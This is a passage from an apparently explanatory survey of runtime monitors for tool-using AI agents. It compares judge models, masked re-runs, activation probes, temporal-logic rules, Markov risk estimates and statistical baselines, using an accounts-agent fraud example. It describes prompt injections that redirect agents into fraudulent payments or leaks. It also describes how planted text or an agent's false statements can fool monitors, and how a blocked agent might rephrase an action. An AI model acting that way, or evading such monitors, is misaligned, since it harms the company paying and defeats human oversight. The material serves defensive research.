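Zheng and colleagues then multiply *A* by two weights. The first is larger for whichever class, safe or unsafe, has fewer examples in the batch. The second is larger for the class on which the judge is currently less accurate, and equals 1 + 2 × the shortfall in accuracy. If the judge gets 75% of safe cases and 85% of unsafe cases right, and the target is equal accuracy, the second weight for each safe case is 1 + 2 × 0.10 = 1.2 (leaving aside a small margin that the procedure ignores).

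Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the weights raised accuracy on safe cases from 75.3% to 78.4% but lowered it on unsafe cases from 88.3% to 86.4%. The gain was larger when StepGuard guarded a working agent on AgentDojo, a set of email, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injected instructions. The agent completed 90.7% of harmless tasks instead of 85.3%, while the rate of successful attacks rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

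Zheng and colleagues tested the same agent on two more benchmarks. AgentDyn has longer tasks, in which outside text sometimes contains instructions that the agent should follow. In AgentHarm, the user's own request is malicious.

| Benchmark and measure | No guard | Qwen3-4B, without the training | StepGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 25.1% | 12.3% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo, harmless tasks completed | 89.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
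| AgentDyn, successful attacks | 21.2% | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| AgentDyn, harmless tasks completed | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 22.8 | 14.0 | 3.4 |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks completed | 70.9% | 67.3% | 52.8% |

StepGuard reduced successful attacks by an average of 77.3% across AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The reduction was about 95% on AgentDojo and 56% on AgentDyn. An accounts agent is closer to AgentDyn, because the emails it receives mix hostile instructions with legitimate ones.

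AgentHarm shows that checking an action against the user's goal is not enough when the goal itself is harmful. A fraudulent payment, for example, passes the check if an employee asked for it. StepGuard's prompt therefore also instructs the second model to consider what the action would do and whom it could harm. StepGuard cut the harm score sharply, but completion of harmless tasks fell by 18 percentage points.

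Each check took about 0.6 seconds and made AgentDojo tasks take 7.24% longer. That delay would hardly matter in a weekly payment run.

StepGuard's training data and labels came largely from other models, so a test on human-checked runs is useful. In 100 such runs, half of them unsafe, it flagged 88% of the unsafe runs and 24% of the safe ones. Half of the safe runs exposed the agent to an attack that the agent did not carry out, which makes them harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

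### Where the trained judge goes wrong

Zheng and colleagues also read all 575 mistakes StepGuard made on five benchmarks of recorded actions and runs. Of these, 307 were false alarms and 268 were misses.

| False alarms | Count | Misses | Count |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 | Malicious intent not recognised | 53 |
| Danger present, but agent handled it safely | 79 | Tool's effect or malicious use misunderstood | 47 |
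| Poor work mistaken for a safety risk | 64 | Authorisation or privacy limit overlooked | 47 |
| Authorised external action | 10 | Risk that builds over several steps | 47 |
| Broad but authorised task | 5 | Injection that depends on context | 44 |
| Other | 15 | Harmful or false content | 18 |
| | | Other | 12 |

The printing firm's legitimate account change belongs to the largest group of false alarms. The second group would include a run in which the accounts agent reads the fraudulent email, ignores it and pays the account on file. Matched examples were supposed to teach these distinctions, but the two groups still make up 69% of the false alarms. A company could probably reduce them by giving the judge explicit evidence of authorisation, such as a record that an employee approved this change for this supplier.

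The misses have no dominant cause. To avoid them, a judge has to understand what a tool actually does, who may authorise it and how earlier steps affect later ones. They are therefore harder to fix by giving the judge one extra fact, and avoiding some of them requires history that a monitor that sees only one action would not have.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

A model that judges tool calls checks each one just before it runs. Agents often write out their reasoning first, and a changed goal may appear earlier in that reasoning, for example as a new line in the plan.

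*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source set of guards that Meta uses in production. One guard, AlignmentCheck, uses a large language model, prompted with a few worked examples, to check the agent's reasoning during the run for contradictions and departures from the user's goal.

In an example from the LlamaFirewall paper, a travel-planning agent reads a review site containing hidden instructions to collect the user's chat history and send it to an outside server. A smaller model, PromptGuard 2, first scans the page for phrases that openly try to override an agent's instructions. If PromptGuard 2 misses the attack, the agent may begin summarising the user's conversations. AlignmentCheck is meant to detect that this is unrelated to planning a trip and stop the run before the agent sends anything.

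PromptGuard 2 detected 97.5% of attacks in a private English test while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless inputs. But a polite request to change bank details contains none of the phrases it detects, so the accounts agent would depend on AlignmentCheck. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that AlignmentCheck prevents injections hidden in outside text better than earlier approaches, though they still call it experimental.

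Reading the reasoning gives the judge more time, but makes the judge depend on what the agent writes. The agent may change the account number without mentioning a change of plan, or write that the supplier confirmed the new details. Anthropic avoids this dependence by hiding the agent's prose from its classifier.

### Re-running the step without the user's task

It is also possible to test for a changed goal without asking any model for an opinion. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the idea that a hijacked agent takes its next action mainly because of the text it has read, whatever the user asked for. In symbols, after a successful attack:

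P(next action | user's task, earlier actions, tool results) ≈ P(next action | tool results)

MELON checks for a manipulated goal by running the agent's next step twice. The normal run uses the full context, including the user's task. The masked run keeps only the tool results and replaces the user's task with a neutral one, which is to summarise the results and carry out any instructions in them. If both runs propose similar tool calls, those calls probably come from text in the tool results.

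In the furniture supplier fraud, the normal run proposes to replace the account number. The masked run has no information about this week's payments, but it reads the instruction in the email and proposes the same edit. MELON converts each call into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computes the similarity of the two lists. It raises an alert if the similarity exceeds 0.8. For some tools, it compares only selected arguments, such as the recipient of an email but not the body.

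The two runs may reach the hostile instruction at different times, because the normal run often works on the user's task first. MELON therefore stores every call from the masked run and compares each new call in the normal run with all of them.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on 629 AgentDojo attack cases, each with four styles of injected instruction. With GPT-4o as the agent, MELON reduced the average share of successful attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%, and from 51.03% to 0.95% for the most effective style. But an alert ends the run, so the user's work also stops. Under the most effective style, the share of cases in which the agent completed the user's task without carrying out the attack fell from 54.05% to 32.91%. Without any attack, the share of tasks it completed fell from 80.41% to 68.04%.

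MELON flagged nine of the 97 harmless tasks, a false-positive rate of 9.28% per run. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks, not mistakes. A company may agree and forbid such requests, but until then its staff will receive alerts about work that an employee asked for.

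This could be a serious problem for an accounts agent, since an invoice is a request for payment. In the masked run, the agent might read a genuine invoice and propose to pay it. In the normal run, it would propose the same payment because the employee asked for it, so the two calls would match. MELON would work better on edits to supplier records, which genuine invoices seldom request.

Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that got past MELON on three agents. In 48 of them, the attack worked through the agent's reply to the user, so there was no harmful tool call to compare. MELON would miss an assistant that tells an employee to pay the wrong account for the same reason. The masked run roughly doubles the number of model calls, but the two runs can proceed in parallel and add little delay.

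The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee for a version that uses several masked runs with different neutral tasks and averages their similarity scores. If harmless actions have an average similarity μ that is below the threshold θ, the chance of a false alarm with *n* masked runs is at most:

exp(−2*n*(θ − μ)²)

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and *n* = 100, this gives exp(−8), or about 0.03%, though Zhu and colleagues print a slightly lower figure. A matching formula applies to misses, and both formulas assume that the masked runs make independent errors. But the runs would use the same model to read the same email, so an email that misleads one run is likely to mislead others. In this example, the guarantee also requires 100 extra model calls per step, which few companies would pay for.

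### Looking inside the model

A changed goal may also be detectable in the activations of the agent's language model, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these numbers change recognisably when the model reads an instruction hidden in outside text.

One detection method records the model's activations twice, once after the model reads only the user's task and again after it reads the task together with the outside text. The first set of activations is subtracted from the second, and a simple classifier is trained on the difference. The classifier multiplies each number in the difference by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the outside text contains an injected instruction.

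The detection measure was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the best classifiers reached at least 0.99, even on kinds of attack absent from the training data. They could also distinguish a direct instruction to answer a question from the same question included naturally in a paragraph.

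The classifier scored lower, at 0.934, on about 13,000 harder examples, which included longer documents, other languages and synthetic emails. Its score rose to 0.989 after Abdelnabi and colleagues retrained it on similar material. A company that used this method would need training examples from its own work. It would also have to run the model itself or get access to the activations, which most commercial services don't provide.

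A more basic difficulty for an accounts agent is that the classifier detects whether the model has noticed an instruction, not whether it has obeyed it. The signal was about as strong when the model ignored the injected instruction as when it followed it. Abdelnabi and colleagues intended this, because they regard any instruction from outside text as a violation, even a harmless one. But a supplier's ordinary request to resend a receipt could then trigger the same alarm as the fraud. The method is therefore better suited to an agent that only summarises documents than to one that must respond to them.

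### Misleading the judge

A watchdog agent that reads the trace also reads any text an attacker has put there, so prompt injection could influence its verdict just as it influences the accounts agent. The injection can also influence the verdict indirectly, if the watchdog accepts a false statement by the accounts agent as evidence.

Good results on standard benchmarks are little evidence that a judge model can withstand attacks designed to fool it. The AgentDojo attacks try to redirect the agent and don't target a particular judge, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover adversaries who adapt to the guard.

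The usual response is to show the judge less, for example only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, as Anthropic does. ORBIT offers some support for this, since the one-action monitor stopped as many compromised agents as the guardian, which had a longer view. The attacker's words can still reach the judge through a call's arguments, for example in the body of an email or a note for the supplier's file. The software could pass on only the recipient, amount and account number, much as MELON ignores the body of an email, but the judge could not then assess the note.

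A model without tools can also summarise the outside text first. Hagag and colleagues tested this by giving summaries to the agents rather than to a judge. The share of bugs fixed in harmless runs fell by 9.2 percentage points because the summaries left out useful detail. A judge that read summaries would probably miss detail too, and hostile text could still influence the summary.

Showing the judge less would also make it even harder to catch risks that build over several steps and injections that depend on context. These accounted for at least 91 of StepGuard's 268 misses.

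A company can get some of the benefit of both views by using two judges, one given only the request and the call and the other given the full history. If the software blocks a call whenever either score reaches the threshold, the first judge can still block a call when hostile text in the history has misled the second. Adding a second judge requires another model call and causes more false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless calls, the two together will wrongly flag between 2% and 4%, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.

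The company also has to decide what to tell the agent after a block. StepGuard prompts the agent to reconsider but withholds the judge's reasoning, while Anthropic's classifier gives a reason. A reason helps an agent that has made a mistake find a permitted alternative, but it can also help a hijacked agent rephrase the same action. For payments and account changes, it is therefore safer to send the explanation only to the human reviewer.

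## Checking tool calls against rules and predicted outcomes

Whenever the monitored agent proposes a tool call, ordinary software evaluates a rule, such as one that compares an account number with a list of approved ones. A persuasive email can mislead a watchdog agent, but it cannot change the result of this comparison. A reviewer can also see exactly why the rule fired.

### Rules over one call and over a sequence

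A rule specifies which tool calls it applies to, what makes such a call suspicious and how the software should respond. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing such rules. In its example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, meaning their son, but they may also know a colleague named Bob. The rule applies to every transfer and checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If not, the agent pauses until the user confirms. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action or prompt the model to re-examine its plan.

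The accounts agent could have these two rules:

| | Payment rule | Payroll rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Every call that prepares a payment | Every call that sends a message |
| Condition | The account number first appeared in an email | The recipient is outside the company, and the agent has read payroll data earlier in the run |
| Response | Hold the payment until an employee verifies the account | Block the message and alert a reviewer |

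The payment rule catches a case that the watchdog agent missed, in which the monitored agent copies the fraudulent account number into the payment without changing the supplier's record. The software searches the log for where the number first appears and reads its source label. The search has to cover earlier runs too. If one run saves the fraudulent number in the supplier's record and the next run pays it, the second run's log shows only that the number came from the company's own records. The supplier's record must therefore keep the original source of each account number.

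The payroll rule covers a sequence of calls, because neither reading payroll data nor emailing a supplier is suspicious by itself. The software sets a flag when the agent reads the data and checks the flag before each message. In the notation of temporal logic, which describes the order of events, the rule fires when:

send(*m*) ∧ external(*m*) ∧ ONCE read_payroll

Here *m* is the message, ∧ means "and", and ONCE means "at some earlier point". The rule would also block a harmless message confirming receipt of an invoice if the agent had read payroll data first. The company could avoid most of these false alarms by handling payroll in separate runs. But the rule would miss payroll figures that the agent saves in a note and sends during a later run, unless the software copies the flag to the note.

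*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes this kind of monitoring as the most immediately deployable material it covers. It also notes that the simplest temporal logic cannot express arithmetic. A limit of three payments in six hours therefore needs a richer language that can count events within a period.

In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions in ten categories of simulated household task and all traffic violations in the driving scenarios. The tests covered known kinds of hazard, so the results mostly reflect how well rules work when the person writing them has foreseen the danger. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model give some idea of how many hazards a rule writer can miss. On household tasks, 95.56% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards.

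### Allowing only what the task needs

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that blocks any tool call its policy doesn't list. The policy specifies which tools an agent may call and which arguments it may use. A list of forbidden actions would instead allow any call it left out.

In Progent, a language model writes a policy for each task and updates it as the agent learns more. A single policy covering all of the accounts agent's work would have to allow both payments and edits to supplier records. For this week's invoices, the first policy might allow only mailbox searches and invoice look-ups. Once the agent has found the invoices, the model might propose allowing payments to the accounts on file. After the fraudulent email arrives, the model might also propose allowing an edit to the furniture supplier's record.

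The model that updates the policy reads the same email as the agent, so the email could mislead it too. Progent therefore checks every proposed update with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked, the update needs explicit approval. Otherwise it takes effect immediately. Restricting payments to one account would be automatic, but letting the agent edit supplier records would require approval, so the email could not expand the agent's permissions by itself.

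On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Keeping requests rare helps because people who face many of them approve dangerous ones, as Anthropic's test of coding sessions showed. An operator can also configure Progent to refuse all expansions, which could leave tasks unfinished, or to approve them all, which removes the protection.

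*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies two limits of Progent. It checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop an attack that works through the agent's answer to the user. Its guarantees also depend on correct and complete policies, which are hard for both people and language models to write. For example, if a policy allows payments to any account, the agent can pay a fraudulent one without triggering a request for approval.

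### Harm from permitted calls

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of a banking agent. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, it pays a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the other, it pays an account number that appears only in an email. A rule that permits these three tools allows both runs, and even close inspection of the final call cannot distinguish them, because they differ in where the account number came from.

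Kekatos and colleagues tested how well rules about earlier events work by replaying recorded runs from public benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing program that checks event logs against temporal logic formulas. They began with five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one class of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, making a payment, sending data out or changing a setting.

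In AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, at least one rule fired in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). With so few harmless runs, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 22.0% to 37.8%. In the hypothetical month with 9,900 harmless runs and 100 harmful ones, the measured rates would produce 70 correct alerts and about 2,900 false ones. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could help select runs for human review but should not block actions automatically.

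The rate is high because AgentDojo gives the agent one user message at the start of each run and no chance to ask for approval. Every payment therefore counts as unapproved, and the five rules amount to a list of risky tools. The problem was worst in the banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

In a working company, employees can approve actions. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent must ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change. The same five rules would probably raise fewer false alarms on such runs, but the study could not measure how well they detect attacks, because τ-bench contains none. An accounts system would need to record exactly what the employee approved, including the payee and amount.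 Otherwise, approval of one payment would satisfy the rule for every later payment in the run.

Kekatos and colleagues also tested a rule similar to the accounts agent's payment rule. It fires on a transfer only if the account number has not appeared earlier in the account data as a sender or recipient. The comparison below uses GPT-4o's banking runs and applies one rule at a time.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
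|---|---:|---:|
| Flag every unapproved payment | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Flag payments to unknown accounts | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |

Twenty-five harmless runs are too few to show how large the improvement is, but across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. The remaining false alarms are payments to accounts that don't appear in the earlier data, which a cautious company might want to verify anyway. Missed attacks are harder to reduce, since even a rule that flags every payment missed about a fifth of them. Those attacks caused harm without any call that the monitor classed as a payment.

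A rule that relies on the agent's history can fail if an attacker tampers with that history. In a further test, text planted in the trace made the monitor treat the attacker's account as known in 94% of the banking runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to treat an account number as known only if it was returned by a look-up that the agent had actually made. The planted text no longer had any effect, and the rates of detection and false alarms stayed the same. This protection assumes that the attacker has not compromised the database behind the look-up.

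Rules can also give some warning before harm occurs. In 52.4% of GPT-4o's successful attacks, one of the five general rules fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, which is early enough to stop it if the software holds the call until the check finishes.

Rules of this kind work poorly when the harm depends on what a text says. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that includes many privacy leaks and instances of unsafe advice, the five rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. A message that discloses salaries and one that confirms a delivery can use the same tool and recipient, so telling them apart requires a model that reads the content.

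### Estimating the chance of an unsafe outcome

The rules above fire when the agent proposes a suspicious call, which leaves too little time to prevent some dangers. For example, a rule against collisions is of little use to a self-driving car that can no longer stop. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses records of past runs to estimate how likely the current situation is to lead to an unsafe one.

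ProbGuard describes each moment of a run by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions that an expert chooses. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, so three questions give at most eight states, and the expert marks which ones are unsafe. ProbGuard then counts how often past runs moved from each state to every other state and converts the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one.

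A chain for the accounts agent could have two ordinary states. In state A, the agent is working through invoices. In state B, it has just read an unverified request to change bank details. The unsafe state is a prepared payment to an unverified account. Suppose the company has logs of 113 past runs, all of which began in A:

| From | To | Times in the logs | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---:|---:|
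| A | B | 77 | (77 + 1) / (128 + 2) = 0.6 |
| A | End of run | 51 | (51 + 1) / (128 + 2) = 0.4 |
| B | Unsafe state | 7 | (7 + 1) / (77 + 3) = 0.1 |
| B | End of run | 55 | (55 + 1) / (77 + 3) = 0.7 |
| B | A | 15 | (15 + 1) / (77 + 3) = 0.2 |

The formula adds 1 to the count of every possible move, so a move that never occurred in the logs still has a nonzero probability. It also adds the number of possible moves from that state to the denominator.

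Let *r*(A) and *r*(B) be the chances of eventually reaching the unsafe state from A and B. A run in A can become unsafe only by way of B. A run in B can become unsafe immediately or after returning to A. This gives two equations:

*r*(A) = 0.6 × *r*(B)

*r*(B) = 0.1 + 0.2 × *r*(A)

Substituting the first into the second gives *r*(B) = 0.1 + 0.12 × *r*(B), so *r*(B) = 0.1 / 0.88, or about 0.114, and *r*(A) is about 0.068. If the company sets the alert threshold at a risk of 0.1, the monitor raises no alert in A but raises one as soon as the agent enters B, before the agent has prepared any payment. ProbGuard's threshold is instead the lowest acceptable chance of remaining safe, which would be 0.9 here.

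About 89% of the runs that enter B would have ended safely, so most of these alerts would be false alarms even if the model's probabilities were exactly right. That might be acceptable if an alert only prompts an employee to phone the supplier, but not if it cancels the whole payment run.

The first test of ProbGuard used a simulated self-driving system, which doesn't rely on a language model. The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios, but no tested safety threshold combined long warnings in most scenarios with few false alarms. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in three scenarios the average warning came less than a second before the violation. The false-positive rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7, where the average warning came more than 13 seconds before the violation in all but one scenario.

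The second test used a household agent running on GPT-4o-mini. When the predicted chance of staying safe fell below the threshold, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt so that the agent could change its plan.

| Response to an alert | Safety threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
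| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the agent preserved far more of its usefulness than stopping it at the same threshold. Compared with stopping at 0.5, warning also did better on unsafe runs and let the agent complete more tasks. But the agent can ignore a warning, so a note in its prompt would be weak protection if an email had already changed the accounts agent's goal.

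Each check took about 100 milliseconds in the driving test. For the household agent, the calculation initially took 430 milliseconds. Calculating the risk of every state in advance reduced this to under 50 milliseconds for models with up to 32 states.

The shortage of data would be a bigger problem for a company than the delay. In the tests, ProbGuard learned each model from only 30 runs, fewer than the paper's analysis requires for a statistical guarantee. Payment fraud may not occur once in 30 runs. If the accounts agent had entered B 30 times without any fraud, the formula would still estimate the chance of moving directly to the unsafe state as 1/33, or about 3%, entirely because of the added 1.

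The model can also leave out a relevant fact. If no question records whether an employee has phoned the supplier, the model puts verified and unverified requests in the same state and assigns them the same risk. Past frequencies also don't predict what an attacker will do next, since a new fraud campaign can change them suddenly. ProbGuard therefore seems better suited to recurring accidents than to attacks, and its tests included no attacks on agents.

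### Correcting tool errors

Another check on tool calls has a much lower published false-positive rate than the approval rules. GuardianAgentBench (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Guardian Agent Bench*) is a set of 580 scenarios in areas such as email, customer service and finance. The tools work normally in 398 of them. The other 182 introduce a difficulty, which can be an injected instruction, an error message, missing data, too much data or several results where the agent expected one.

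Before each round of tool calls, their guardrail checks that the arguments are valid, that the agent has not skipped a necessary tool, and that the call is relevant and not redundant. If a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its plan up to twice. If the problem remains, the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person. Naik and colleagues describe the checks as rule-based, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out all three. The guardrail is therefore closer to a watchdog agent with a fixed checklist than to the rules in AgentSpec.

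Without the guardrail, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 scenarios and passed 429. Adding the guardrail turned 30 of the failures into successes, a recovery rate of 19.9%. It also turned two of the successes into failures, which is the reported false-positive rate of 0.5%.

Most of these failures have little to do with security. A scenario fails if the answer is wrong or the agent's calls differ from the expected sequence. Opus 4.5's most common tool-call error was omitting a required call, such as a check for conflicts before creating a calendar event, which accounted for 45.8% of its classified failures. Repeated calls made up 22.3%, and invalid arguments and wrong tools about 15% each. The classification has no category for an agent that follows an attacker's instruction, so the recovery rate is weak evidence about goal manipulation. It is more relevant to mistakes such as an accounts agent forgetting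 to match an invoice with its purchase order.

The two false-positive rates also count different things:

| Check | Harmful or failed runs | Harmless or successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Five approval rules | Flagged 70.1% of successful attacks | Flagged 29.3% of 123 runs |
| GuardianAgentBench guardrail | Repaired 19.9% of failed scenarios | Turned 0.5% of 429 successes into failures |

The figure for the approval rules includes every harmless run in which any rule fires, while the guardrail's figure includes only runs that ended worse. If the guardrail wrongly objected to a call and the agent then finished another way, the run would still count as a success. Anyone reviewing alerts needs the number of objections, which could be much higher than two.

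Even the lower rate is uncertain, because two cases out of 429 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 1.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and graded the results, so the guardrail may apply the same criteria for a correct run as the grader. The grader's results matched human judgement in 56 of the 60 cases checked. Most of the authors work for Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms in the benchmark, although the detailed guardrail test used a different platform.

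### Checking again when the action takes effect

A tool call can pass every rule and still become unsafe before it takes effect. For instance, after an agent's payment to a supplier passes the checks, a colleague might mark the supplier's account as disputed. The software can check again at the moment of payment, but it has to distinguish changes that matter, like the dispute, from those that don't, like a new phone number in the supplier's record.

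Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three such checks. The broadest blocks an action if anything in the system has changed since the agent read the data. A version check blocks it if the particular record has changed. A condition check looks again at the facts that make the action safe. Applied to the payment, they would work like this:

| Change before the payment | Any change | Version check | Condition check |
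|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier changes its address | Block | Allow | Allow |
| This supplier changes its phone number | Block | Block | Allow |
| A colleague marks this supplier's account as disputed | Block | Block | Block |

Zheng and colleagues tested the three checks on sixteen database operations, such as granting access or deleting a file, while another program changed the data. None of the checks allowed an unsafe action in the main tests. But across 1,600 harmless changes, the broadest check blocked the action every time, the version check blocked it 80% of the time, and the condition check never blocked it.

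The 80% depends on the experiment's design, because the version check blocked the action in all 1,280 cases where the harmless change touched the record and in none of the other 320. In a separate test with many simultaneous changes, it unnecessarily blocked between 4.8% and 45.5% of all attempts, depending on how many of the changes were harmless. Suppliers' records rarely change, so a version check would probably interrupt few payments.

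The condition check tests only the conditions on its list. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the list did not cover, such as an expired approval or a file marked for deletion that another program had begun to use. The condition check allowed the unsafe action in all five cases. The version check stopped three, because in those cases the record had changed. For payments, a company could use both checks, accepting a few unnecessary delays to guard against conditions nobody thought to list. Neither check would detect a relevant change in another table, such as a newly blocked supplier, unless someone wrote a rule that checked that table.

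The version number must also come from the monitoring software's own record. When the check used the number the agent supplied, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, because some models wrote down a different number from the one they had read. No decisions led to an unsafe change when the check used the software's own record.

Zheng and colleagues then examined what agents do after a block. Agents tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown possibly outdated data. The rate fell to 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and given the current value. This supports giving the agent a reason for a block, although the experiment involved accidental conflicts and no attackers. For a payment, the software could report to the agent that the supplier's record had changed and show the current record, while sending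 any suspicion of fraud only to the reviewer.

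## Detecting unusual behaviour with statistical baselines

A payment rule that looks for unverified account numbers won't detect a hijacked accounts agent copying the company's list of suppliers. A statistical baseline might, because bulk copying departs from the agent's normal behaviour. But it can also flag legitimate work that is unusual and miss fraud that looks ordinary.

### Building a baseline for the accounts agent

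The monitor's developers first choose features, which are quantities that software can compute from the trace of a session (one run of the agent). An unusual value for any feature can be a sign of certain problems, but it can also have harmless causes.

| Feature | Possible trouble | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per session | Bulk copying of records | A year-end audit |
| Rare order of tools | A step that an attacker added | A correction that an employee requested |
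| New recipients or bank accounts | A fraudulent payment or a leak | A new supplier |
| Volume of data read or sent | A leak | An export for the auditors |
| Retries | An agent that is stuck or looking for a way round a block | An outage at the bank |
| Tokens used | A loop | A long contract |

Next, the company collects normal sessions and summarises each feature. The sample should cover the agent's whole cycle of work, because a year-end audit will look new against a baseline fitted on sessions from February to November. For a count, the simplest summary is the mean, *μ*, and the standard deviation, *σ*, which measures how far sessions typically fall from the mean. For the order of tools, the summary could be how often one tool followed another. The monitor scores each new session against these summaries, and the company refits the baseline when it changes the agent's model, tools or duties.

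The usual score for a count *x* is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between the count and the mean:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Suppose the accounts agent makes 4 tool calls per session on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the monitor raises an alert at a score of 3 or more. A session of 40 calls scores (40 − 4) / 2 = 18.

| Session | Tool calls | z-score | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
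| A hijacked agent copies the supplier list | 40 | 18 | Correct alert |
| The agent carries out a year-end audit | 30 | 13 | False alarm |
| A hijacked agent makes one payment to a new, fraudulent account | 4 | 0 | Miss |

A threshold of 15 would avoid flagging the audit and still catch the copying, but it would miss a hijacked session of 32 calls, which scores 14. No threshold on this feature would catch the fraudulent payment without also flagging about half of the agent's ordinary work.

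A high z-score is also weaker evidence than a bell curve would suggest. Under a bell curve, only about one harmless session in 740 would score above 3, but the true share is often larger because call counts cannot fall below zero and are occasionally very high. As with a watchdog agent's scores, it is safer to set the threshold from past sessions, for instance at a level that only 1% of harmless ones exceed.

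### Adding a feature for new accounts

To catch the fraudulent payment, the monitor can count payments to account numbers that the company has never paid before. It has to count account numbers rather than suppliers, because the furniture supplier isn't new. Suppose 5% of past sessions included one such payment and the rest included none. The mean is then 0.05 and the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.218. A session with one payment to a new account scores (1 − 0.05) / 0.218, or about 4.4, which is enough for an alert.

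The monitor also flags every session that pays a new supplier, or an existing one that has changed banks. If past frequencies continue, it will wrongly flag about 5% of harmless sessions. On this feature, the baseline works much like a written rule against paying unknown accounts, adding only a measure of how rare such payments are. Each extra feature, like a second judge, also adds false alarms.

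The audit needs a different remedy. The company could fit a separate baseline for audits, with a mean of 30 calls and a standard deviation of 5, and compare each session with whichever baseline is closer. The audit would then score 0, but the session that copies the supplier list would score (40 − 30) / 5 = 2 against the audit baseline, so the monitor would miss it. The software could avoid this by using the audit baseline only when the employee's stored request is for an audit.

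### Learning the normal order of tool calls

An inserted step may be detectable from the order of tool calls even when the number of calls is normal. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns this order from past runs. It arranges the tools in levels by which come earlier, and treats tools on the same level as interchangeable. It then divides each past run into short sequences that respect these levels. A language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs, for example that a complaint of knee pain leads to an orthopaedic referral.

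A new run has to pass two checks: its sequences must have occurred before, and their conditions must fit. In the accounts example, the agent might normally search the mailbox, look up an invoice and prepare a payment. If no past run edited a supplier's record between the last two steps, the first check flags the fraudulent edit. If past runs include such edits because some suppliers changed banks, the sequence is familiar and only the second check can catch the fraudulent one.

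Liu and colleagues tested the system on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that handles purchase requests. They recorded 1,300 normal runs and constructed 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs followed a new sequence, and half followed a familiar one that did not fit the request. The comparison below shows how well three language models judged the purchasing agent's runs with and without the learned structure.

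| Model | Precision, model alone | Recall, model alone | Precision, with structure | Recall, with structure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 98.1% | 34.7% | 76.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.5% | 49.0% | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.0% | 75.7% | 93.0% | 93.3% |

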